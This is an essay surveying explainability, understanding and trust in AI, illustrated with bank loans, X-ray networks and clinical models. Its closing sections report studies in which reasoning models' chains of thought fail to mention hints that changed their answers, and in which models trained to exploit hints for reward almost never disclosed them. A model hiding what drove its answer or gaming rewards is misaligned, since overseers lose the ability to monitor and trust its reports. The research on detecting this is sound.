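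Fleisher concedes to critics such as Rudin that a simple imitation works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, but he argues that it can still provide significant understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet it helps people understand gases because the interactions hardly matter under many conditions. LIME similarly sets the influence of unimportant inputs to zero, which draws attention to the others. In one case, it revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People could see from this that the classifier would fail on other photographs, even without an exact account of the network.

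Sullivan agrees that a distortion can be useful, but she wants evidence that it is harmless. She describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing time, assumed nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The shortcut put too much of the blame on farms.

One of Sullivan's proposed tests for an explanation is to remove every input it treats as irrelevant and check whether the model's decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that had done this, and the existing evidence was discouraging. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases, and other researchers had made LIME and SHAP hide the most important input. Fleisher is right that an inexact explanation can provide understanding, but someone still has to check whether a particular one does.

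Even a perfect explanation of a model doesn't show that the model works the way the world does. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that tests of reliability compare a model's predictions with what happened, while tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Neither compares the model's workings with processes in the world, so making the tests stricter wouldn't show whether the two match. A faithful explanation might show that a network relies on missed payments to predict default, but not that missed payments cause default, since losing a job could cause both. Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that people also use other evidence, such as established theory or experiments.

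### Comparing a mental model with the system

Some psychologists define understanding in terms of mental models. Martens and colleagues quote the psychologist Johnson-Laird, who says that understanding means having "a working model of the phenomenon in your mind".

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to get the person to express it. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) reviews several ways of doing this. Researchers may interview people while walking through their workplace with them, or question them elsewhere. They may also ask people to draw the connections between ideas or to arrange the ideas in space.

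In one study that Merry and colleagues discuss, nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons sorted cards to show the order of the tasks in an operation and who was responsible for each. Comparing the results shows where people's mental models overlap and where they conflict. If a surgeon and a nurse each believe that a critical task is the other's job, nobody does it. This is usually more dangerous than each believing the task is their own, in which case they may both do it.

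A person's mental model is easier to compare with a computer system in one respect, because researchers can run the system. A bank could show an officer 20 applications and ask her to predict each verdict and name one change that would reverse it. It could then run both versions of each application through the network. If her predictions are right but her changes don't work, she has noticed a pattern without finding what drives the verdicts. The volunteer in Popowski and colleagues' experiment who ranked shorter posts first would have failed this test, because cutting words from a post would not have moved it up the ranking.

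Asking the officer whether she understands the network would be a poor substitute, because people tend to believe they understand things better than they do. Sokol and Flach cite this tendency, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking people to explain something helps them notice how much they don't know.

### A definition based on shared mental models

Merry and colleagues base a definition of explainability on this research. They treat an AI system as a member of a medical team and compare explaining its model to drawing out a colleague's mental model so that the team can share it. In their definition, an explanation expresses the model in another form. A good explanation is accurate enough for someone to reproduce the model's results, uses language (including charts and formulas) that its audience can understand, and helps achieve the model's purpose. A model is explainable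 if someone can create a good explanation of it.

One of their three cases is a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. A handbook for primary care summarises the model in coloured charts. The doctor looks up the patient's age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol, and finds a colour that stands for a band of risk, such as 2.5–5%.

Under the definition, the charts are the explanation. Their audience is doctors and patients, and their purpose is to help doctors estimate risk and guide treatment. They are less precise than the model but accurate to the width of a band. Merry and colleagues suggest judging the charts by whether people use and comprehend them and whether patients' health improves, but report no such results. The case therefore illustrates the definition but doesn't show that the charts are a good explanation.

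The model's formula might be a good explanation for a statistician, but not for a patient who wants to know how to reduce his risk. A smoker can learn more by comparing his place on the chart with a similar non-smoker's. He still won't know how the model combines the facts about him, so his understanding is functional, but that may be enough for his purpose.

The comparison with a colleague is loose, since a surgeon can describe her own view of an operation, while people had to design the charts. The definition doesn't need the comparison, because it depends only on accuracy, purpose, audience and language. The accuracy requirement is harder to accept, because no chart would let a reader reproduce the output of a large language model, and a useful account of a single loan refusal wouldn't let anyone reproduce the bank's other decisions. Merry and colleagues apply the requirement less strictly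 elsewhere, accepting the areas that a network highlights on microscope images to show possible cancer.

### Exact detail and gist

The heart charts replace exact figures with broad bands, and research on memory suggests why this helps. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021, NIST IR 8367) draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information in several forms at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact details, while a gist captures what the information means to the person. According to the theory, people don't derive the gist from the verbatim details, and they usually prefer to base decisions on the gist.

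Experts rely on gist more than novices do. Broniatowski describes several programs for detecting malicious behaviour online, tested on data where half the cases are malicious. A novice might think the program with 26.7% accuracy was the worst. An expert would realise that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time, whereas a program with 52.4% accuracy is little better than a coin flip.

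Broniatowski uses this theory to distinguish explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation relates the output to a person's goals and values. One of his examples is a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for nose and throat infections. It estimates that a patient's infection has a 5–10% chance of being bacterial and recommends no antibiotics.

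Suppose the system starts at −3, adds 1.2 for a fever, adds 1.5 for pus on the tonsils and subtracts 0.8 for a cough (the numbers are invented). It then converts the total, *t*, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A patient with a fever and a cough but no pus has a total of −3 + 1.2 − 0.8 = −2.6, which gives a probability of about 7%. Broniatowski addresses both accounts of the output to a doctor, but the explanation would suit a developer and the interpretation a patient.

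| Reader | Account of the output | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Explanation: the starting value and weights give a total of −2.6, or a probability of 7% | Check whether the weights are right |
| Patient | Interpretation: antibiotics almost certainly won't help, they could cause side effects, and unnecessary use could harm others by promoting resistance | Decide whether she is content to go without them |

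Suppose a programmer had made the system add 0.8 for a cough instead of subtracting it. The total would be −1 and the probability about 27%, so the patient might receive antibiotics she didn't need. The interpretation could still make sense to the patient, but a developer who read the weights could find the mistake. But a developer could also know every weight without knowing what a 7% risk means for a patient who is especially prone to bacterial infections.

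An interpretation also involves value judgments. A doctor might prescribe the antibiotics anyway as a precaution, and a patient might care more about a small risk to herself than about resistance. Whoever writes the interpretation has to decide which goals to mention.

### What people ask for and what they already know

People rarely ask for every cause of an event. Miller's 2019 review of research in the social sciences, as Sokol and Flach summarise it, found that people prefer contrastive explanations, which tell them why one thing happened and not another. Suppose the bank with the two-of-three rule refuses the man who has only a steady job but approves his sister, who has a job and savings but, like him, has missed a payment. If he asks why it treated them differently, the answer is her savings account. His missed payment also counted against him, but it doesn't explain the difference.

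Páez warns against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactuals. Suppose a bank refused a man's application because he had missed a payment and had no savings. Those facts about what happened are a contrastive explanation of why the bank refused him instead of approving him. A counterfactual describes something that didn't happen but would have got him approved, and in his case either making the payment or having savings would have been enough.

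People also expect an explanation to be selective. If several events explain an outcome equally well, they tend to prefer the most recent one, and novel information keeps their attention. A bank that followed these preferences might write letters that applicants found satisfying but couldn't act on. Sokol and Flach note that it is useless to tell someone he would have got the loan if he had been ten years younger. A bank that selects reasons could also give whichever true one makes it look best. Sullivan warns of a similar practice, "explanation hacking", which means showing users only the explanations they will find agreeable.

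Sokol and Flach conclude that explainability depends on the recipient. They define it as a process in which someone reaches understanding by reasoning about transparent information using background knowledge. A small decision tree is explainable to a person who knows how to read it and what its inputs mean. Someone without that knowledge may wrongly assume that the question at the top of the tree is the most important.

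A very large tree may be just as transparent, but few people can reason about all of it. A program can do some of the reasoning for them, such as by finding a nearby branch that leads to a different verdict. By this definition, the bank's 400-rule list is transparent to the loan officer but becomes explainable to her only when a person or program helps her reason about it.

### Whether understanding is too subjective to regulate

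If understanding depends on the recipient, the same letter might satisfy the law for one applicant and break it for another. A bank could also blame the reader whenever an explanation failed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) recognises this difficulty, arguing that a theory of explanation for AI must take the audience into account but should also be "reasonably non-subjective".

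One solution is to define understandability mainly by features of the model. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues call a system understandable if it is transparent and interpretable (*Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, 2023). Its inputs, and the features it derives from them, must make sense to people or have a clinical meaning. People must also be able to describe its calculations, give its parameters a clinical meaning, or explore how its outputs change with its inputs. Logistic regression can meet all these conditions.

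An inspector could check much of this without testing any users. But Merry and colleagues point out that even a simple regression may mean little to a patient, and that people with statistical training would probably not understand one with 10,000 terms.

A better solution is to test what people can do. Examiners can test whether someone can drive, even though that ability varies from person to person. Sokol and Flach suggest assessing understanding by questioning the recipient, much as schools do. For example, a regulator could require that at least 80% of a sample of refused applicants, after reading their letters, can identify which of five changes would have reversed the decision. A bank would not break this rule just because one applicant misread a letter. Broniatowski says that no one measure suits everybody, but that researchers may be able to define one for the skills and personalities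 they expect in a particular audience.

The regulator would need to check the answers against the system, not the explanation. People who read the bank's letters about employment records could answer every question about the letters correctly and still be wrong about the network. The test should also use new cases, because people can memorise answers.

In *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence*, Omar and AlAhmad (2026) accept that explanations must suit their audience but deny that the immediate user's preferences decide whether an explanation is adequate. Experts and other people affected by the system may notice errors or harms that the user misses.

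Researchers don't always check how people use explanations. Joyce and colleagues reviewed 15 original studies that applied explainable AI to mental health. Five of the six studies based on survey data evaluated how people might understand or use the explanations. Of the eight based on brain imaging or recordings, three did so partially and five not at all.

A regulator who used such tests would still have to choose the tasks and the pass mark. An applicant who knows what would have reversed their refusal may still be unable to tell whether the bank discriminates against a group. Testing whether people can detect discrimination would require different questions, and perhaps auditors instead of applicants.

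## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A loan officer could pass every test of understanding her bank's system and still refuse to rely on it, while people rely every day on machines whose workings they can't describe. The word "trust" is often used for an attitude (trust itself), a behaviour (reliance) and a property of the system (trustworthiness). It helps to separate these before asking whether trust needs understanding.

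Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a neural network to flag chest X-rays that seem to show a collapsed lung. A doctor trusts the network if she believes it will catch collapsed lungs, and she relies on it when she acts on its output, for example by sending a patient home because the X-ray wasn't flagged.

The doctor can rely on the network without trusting it. At night, when no radiologist is on duty, she may act on a flag she doubts because she has nothing better to go on. A colleague may trust the network but not rely on it, because he still reads every X-ray himself. The network's trustworthiness depends on how many collapsed lungs it misses, and neither doctor's opinion or behaviour changes that number.

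### Good will, ability and integrity

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting someone, which means depending on their good will, from merely relying on them, which may mean counting on their habits, fear or self-interest. Baier writes that "We can still rely where we no longer trust." For example, if a poisoner has tampered with food in the local shop, customers may keep buying there because they have no choice. They may count on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits.

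Trust and reliance also differ in how people react to failure. The philosopher Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on him.

As a first approximation, Baier describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. Usually, one person trusts another with something she values and leaves him some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits: a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well.

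In the hospital, a patient trusts the doctor with his health and lets her choose the tests. The doctor's dependence on the network is more like the neighbours' dependence on Kant, because the network has no good will towards her. She may be disappointed if the network misses a collapsed lung, but the patient could fairly feel betrayed if she used it knowing that it missed many.

Trustworthiness requires competence as well as good will, since a kind but incompetent doctor is dangerous. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the truster believes that the other person wants to do her good. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Trust is her willingness to be vulnerable to the other person,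 which depends on these three factors and on how trusting she is in general.

The X-ray network has ability in one domain, and we can't infer from that whether it could find a broken rib. Benevolence and integrity apply better to the company that sells the network than to the network itself. A hospital can sensibly ask whether the company cares about patients and whether it reports failures as promised.

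### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity or unexpected situations keep them from fully understanding it. They describe two failures of reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on automation where its assumptions don't hold. For example, a doctor misuses the X-ray network if she uses it on a six-year-old when the developers tested it only on adults. Disuse means rejecting what the automation can do, as when she ignores every flag after one false alarm.

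Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies this idea to automated driving. A driver who trusts the car too much endangers himself and others, and one who trusts it too little keeps steering when the automation would drive more safely. More trust is therefore not always better. If a doctor learns that nobody tested the network on children and trusts it less with them as a result, the doctor's trust has become better calibrated.

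Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge. The doctor could use the network to decide which X-rays to read first but still read them all. If the network does well on some patients and badly on others, no single level of trust is right for it, so she also needs to know what she is trusting it to do.

### Trust that a contract will hold

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust so that it requires a perceived risk. In their account, a person trusts an AI system to keep a particular contract, which can be any expectation about what the system will do. She must believe that the system can keep it and accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. A doctor who has already spotted the collapsed lung herself risks nothing by agreeing with the network's flag, so her agreement doesn't show that she trusts the network.

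They argue that the contract must be explicit, using the example of a model that does no better than guessing overall. Suppose an early version of the X-ray network gave correct answers for 90% of patients who stood for their X-ray and 10% of an equal number who were lying down. A doctor who knew only that it was right half the time would have no use for it. Once she learned the pattern, she could trust the same network with standing patients, because she could tell which of its answers were likely to be correct.

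One contract for the current network might be that it flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults, and another that it works equally well for men and women. The doctor can trust the network on one contract and distrust it on the other. Jacovi and colleagues suggest the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines as a source of useful contracts.

A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, researchers can test this by changing the system. The hospital could run a trial on old X-rays, replace the network with a much worse version, and see whether doctors' trust fell. If they trusted the system because of its polished screen, their trust would stay the same, and would be unwarranted even if the original network was excellent.

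The loan officer's trust in her bank's network fails this test because it rests on the network's letters, which would be just as convincing if the verdicts were random. Her trust is unwarranted, even though the network does sort applicants well. Distrust can also be warranted. A doctor who knows where the X-ray network fails can distrust it there and use it safely elsewhere.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from following the system's reasoning and finding that it matches what good reasoning should be. They compare this to trusting a doctor because she cites respected studies. A radiologist would gain intrinsic trust in the network if she could see that it used the thin line at the edge of the lung, as she does. A patient could not gain intrinsic trust even if the model were a small decision tree, because he doesn't know what a radiologist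 ought to look for.

*Extrinsic* trust comes from the system's behaviour, much as people trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or a set of test cases. The person has to trust the evaluation as well as the system, because a good score on the wrong X-rays would give her no reason to trust the network.

Intrinsic trust has its own weakness, because a person's idea of good reasoning may be wrong, as experts learned from AlphaGo's move 37. A radiologist with a mistaken rule of thumb would be reassured if the network used the same rule.

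### What "trusted" means in computer security

Calling something trusted is usually praise in everyday speech, but in computer security it is closer to a warning. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules about who may do what. A hospital's login server is trusted in this sense because anyone who took control of it could read patients' records. It would still be trusted in this sense if all the staff thought it was badly made.

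*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this usage to the 1970s and 1980s. The US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating computers defined a "trusted computing base" as all the hardware and software that together enforce the security policy. Trusted components, in Gollmann's words, "are those that can hurt you", while engineers reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not fail.

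Whether the X-ray network is trusted in this sense depends on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital had a safety rule that nobody with a collapsed lung goes home untreated, and let the network discharge patients by itself, one missed case could break the rule. If a doctor also read every X-ray, a patient with a collapsed lung would go home untreated only if both the doctor and the network missed it. Adding the doctor would make patients safer and the network less "trusted" in this sense, without changing anyone's opinion of the network.

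Gollmann complains that the security industry stopped observing the distinction. Programmers call code "trusted" when it runs with many privileges, which may suggest that the code is safe. An industry group founded in 1999 to make personal computers more secure used "roots of trust" for components that must behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehaviour. It then described these components as a basis for judging whether a whole machine is trustworthy. Specialists may be able to keep the meanings apart, but Gollmann warns that the public will hear the ordinary one. A manager who read that a component was trusted could take this as a recommendation and miss the warning that its misbehaviour would go undetected.

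### Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

If trust means depending on good will, nobody can trust the X-ray network, only rely on it. The philosopher Hawley's definition supports the same conclusion. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to doing it and to rely on them to meet it. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) adopt this definition and link honesty to trust. They conclude that honesty applies only to AI systems that are appropriate to treat as persons. Ryan argued in 2020 that AI is something to rely on, not to trust.

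Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems. A person may feel betrayed by a system she had credited with intentions, but not by a stool that collapses under her. They therefore call the attitude trust, although they deny that AI has any real intent.

Wood lists Ryan's paper among those that treat trust too simply. He draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who studied how people use words related to trust and found two broad categories. Performance trust concerns whether someone or something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. People mostly apply performance trust to machines. Wood thinks moral trust is sometimes relevant too, for instance when a weapon has safeguards to protect civilians.

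Duede argues that scientists' belief in the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to the way they trust instruments or the way they trust human experts.

Much of this disagreement comes from addressing two different questions. Jacovi and colleagues describe an attitude that people have, while Baier and Hawley describe what would make that attitude fitting. People may treat a chatbot as if it had made them a promise, whether or not it has. Performance trust avoids the problem because it requires neither good will nor commitment. The doctor can be right or wrong to believe that the network will catch a collapsed lung, whether or not her belief counts as trust. But those who object to the word "trust" are right that it would be odd to hold the network responsible for missing one. Any blame would belong to the people who built, bought or used it.

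### Whose trustworthiness is at stake

A patient who agrees to have the network examine his X-ray depends on several parties at once.

| Trustee | What the patient depends on it for | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Flagging collapsed lungs | Tests on new X-rays |
| The developer | Testing honestly and reporting known failures | Audits and past conduct |
| The hospital | Using the network only where it works | Its rules and safety record |

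A developer's honesty does not guarantee that its network is good, and a careless developer can sell a good one by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat trust that rests on the developer's reputation as trust between people, and leave it outside their definition of trust in AI. For example, they say people who face discrimination may have more reason to trust tools made by teams that represent them. The separation is harder to apply to a patient, who usually has no test results and has to judge the network by the hospital that uses it.

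Scientists face a similar problem, because they constantly accept results they can't check themselves. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI is taking on a new role in producing knowledge, and that the widely accepted account of science as a network of trust can't yet accommodate this role.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that assessing the reliability of a computer-based result requires considering the people involved and the ethical stakes, and that doing this responsibly typically takes an institutional division of labour. An emergency doctor, for example, can't test a network on thousands of X-rays between patients. She depends on a radiology department, a regulator or the developer to have tested it, and one of them has to decide how many missed diagnoses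 are too many.

### Trust without understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that researchers can be justified in believing the results of a typical computer simulation even though no person can check all its steps. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This answers an argument for the claim that trust requires understanding, which is that believing a system's answer seems unjustified if nobody can follow and check the steps that produced it.

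In an example from the philosopher Goldman, a good espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck. The customer can benefit from the machine's reliability without knowing anything about pumps or water pressure.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They wrote about simulations, but the hospital could look for similar evidence about its network:

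- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics. Validation compares its results with the world. The hospital could compare the network's flags with CT scans, which show the lungs in more detail.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. The hospital could ask for networks of different designs and check whether they flag the same patients.
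- **A history of successes and failures.** The hospital could find out how similar systems have done elsewhere.
- **Expert knowledge.** Radiologists can judge whether the results make sense. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Each source must itself be reliable, and a researcher who uses one must be able to give reasons for thinking it is. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The requirement also brings back some need for understanding, because somebody has to understand the tests even if the doctor doesn't understand the network.

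Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had first found a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that nobody is justified in judging from a person's face that they are a criminal, however well the network sorts photos. He therefore counts scientific standards and the judgment of a research community as evidence of reliability, along with technical scores.

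Durán presents the case as one where looking inside the network would not have helped, but it is less one-sided than that. He allows in a note that a defender of post-hoc explanations could use them to argue that the network had ignored anything scientifically relevant to crime. The experts who reject the classifier also rely on understanding, though of crime rather than of the network.

### Verification in place of explanation

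*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, from February 2026, calls on researchers to stop trying to justify black boxes with post-hoc explanations and to develop ways of certifying their performance instead. Qualified experts would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its internal workings. The paper defines reliance as practical dependence based on consistent performance and verifiable outputs, and trust as psychological confidence, which can come from understanding or from mere familiarity. Verification therefore gives people grounds to rely on a system whether or not they feel confident in it.

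The paper cites Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable systems, which found that most gave shallow explanations, as evidence that explanations have failed. The analysis also found that interactive explanations, which adapt to the user, helped people most but were the least used, so it supports building better explanations as much as it supports giving up on them.

Verification works well for the X-ray network because a CT scan can soon show whether a lung has collapsed. It works less well for a bank, which may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

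Checking can also become an empty routine. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who only has to approve or reject an AI agent's work can do so without understanding any of it. He proposes that every consequential choice should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. A radiologist who confirms a flag might write that the line on the X-ray is the edge of the lung, and that she would have called it a fold of skin if it had continued past the ribs. Another radiologist can check this without trusting her. The stated reasons are meant to be checked, not to reassure. Lumbroso illustrates the idea mainly with episodes from his own work, which he does not offer as controlled evidence.

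### Conditions that nobody tested

The main objection to relying on tests is that they cover only the conditions that somebody foresaw. Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can test every path through a large piece of software. A program with 80 yes-or-no branches in a row has about 10²⁴ possible paths, and a computer testing a million per second would need 38 billion years to test them all. Testers therefore have to choose which paths to test. They face the same problem with neural networks, which have a vast number of possible inputs.

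Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind any test that uses data. The data must accurately represent the cases that matter, those cases must not change much over time, and the score must measure what was promised in the contract. Each could fail at the hospital. Many patients with collapsed lungs in the test set might already have a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air. A network that had only learned to recognise the tube would score well but miss the untreated patients who need help. The cases could also change if the hospital later bought a new X-ray machine. And if the contract included a promise that the network works equally well for men and women, a high overall score would not show that it does.

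A test on patients without drains would reveal the first problem, but only if someone thought to run it. The hospital could also discover the fault from its own records, but only after some patients had gone home with a collapsed lung. A radiologist who could see what the network was responding to might notice the drain without having suspected it. This is a good reason to want understanding as well as tests, and Doshi-Velez and Kim make a similar point about goals that nobody can fully specify.

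### Updates that undo earlier grounds for trust

Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. Ferrario and Hatherley examine what they call update opacity, when an expert can't tell why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. For example, a hospital might test the old and updated versions of the X-ray network on the same 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs and see which outputs changed, but not why.

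| Patient's position | Collapsed lungs | Caught before the update | Caught after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 800 | 760 (95%) | 792 (99%) |
| Lying down | 200 | 180 (90%) | 168 (84%) |
| All | 1,000 | 940 (94%) | 960 (96%) |

The new version of the network is better overall but worse for patients too ill to stand. Over the past year, a doctor has learned that she can rely on the network at the bedside. Her mental model of it is now outdated, and nothing on her screen shows this.

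Ferrario and Hatherley give several reasons why she might not find out. The developer may not have recorded the change, or the information may be in a technical document she has no time to read during an emergency. It may also be too detailed or too abstract for her to use. Announcing every change would bury the important ones, while banning updates would let the network deteriorate as conditions changed. They propose setting thresholds, so that users are told about a change only if it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. If the hospital set its threshold at a drop of five percentage points for any group of patients, it would have to tell the doctor about this update.

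Ferrario and Hatherley note that many updates that change how people should use an AI system don't trigger a new assessment under the EU AI Act.

Computational reliabilism can accommodate part of this argument, since Durán includes maintenance among the things that make an algorithm reliable. The developer can retest each version before releasing it, but that does not teach the doctor when to trust the new version. Nor can she rely on her understanding of the network, because an accurate explanation of the old version may be wrong about the new one. She still trusts the network as much as ever with patients who are lying down, although it no longer meets the contract to catch 90% of their collapsed lungs.

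## Tests of whether explanations match the computation

Engineers can also test an explanation of a network by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers. Suppose the hospital's software highlights the part of each X-ray that supposedly made the network flag a collapsed lung. With random weights, the network would no longer recognise anything, so the highlights should change. If they stayed the same, they could not have shown how the trained network reached its answers, even if radiologists had found them sensible.

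Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps from some methods changed as they should. Maps from others, including the popular method guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still traced the outline of the main object. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar-looking pictures. The maps that failed the test were easy to read but depended more on the photograph than on the classifier.

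Passing the test is only a first requirement, since a map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong area.

### Influences that a model leaves out

Most tests of language models keep the network fixed and change its input. A researcher adds something to the input, checks that the output changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the addition. The bank's letters would fail such a test if they gave employment as the reason for a refusal, but removing one missed payment from the input reversed the decision.

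Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 to test chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted biases in the prompts, for instance by giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an expert. The biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

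Unlike the bank's letters, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested how large this effect is by cutting the text short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text. According to Young, this dependence varied considerably from task to task.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the tests to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, Young reports. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed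 it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Rewarding the models for correct answers during training made them only modestly more likely to disclose that they had used hints, and the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

The test detects one kind of omission, on questions that a model may be able to answer with little reasoning, so a disclosure rate of 25% doesn't mean that 75% of the model's reasoning is false. A model may be able to leave out less when it needs to write out a long calculation to get the right answer.

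### Newer results on hints

Young tried similar hints, each pointing to a wrong answer, on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. Text hints changed a model's answer to the hinted one 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size alone did not explain the range, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint.

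| What the hint told the model | How often the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

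The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that relied on social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's average acknowledgment rate can therefore be misleading.

The rates also depend on how the chains of thought are judged. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. A second procedure accepted any chain that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A model may mention the professor but present its answer as the result of independent reasoning, and the keyword search would count that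 mention as disclosure.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Neither figure should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly for this reason. Young chose settings meant to make the output repeatable, but compared only one answer given with the hint to one given without it, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the hint.

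People who use these models often see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this gap suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

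Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model without mirroring the computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety.

### Explanations that help predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that hint tests target weaknesses that should disappear as models improve, so a model could pass just by ignoring hints. The models Young tested did not yet ignore hints, which changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers on average, but a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model is still valuable.

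Mayne and colleagues asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

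(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raised the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation would have eliminated. A score of 0 means that the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means that it made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when they read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

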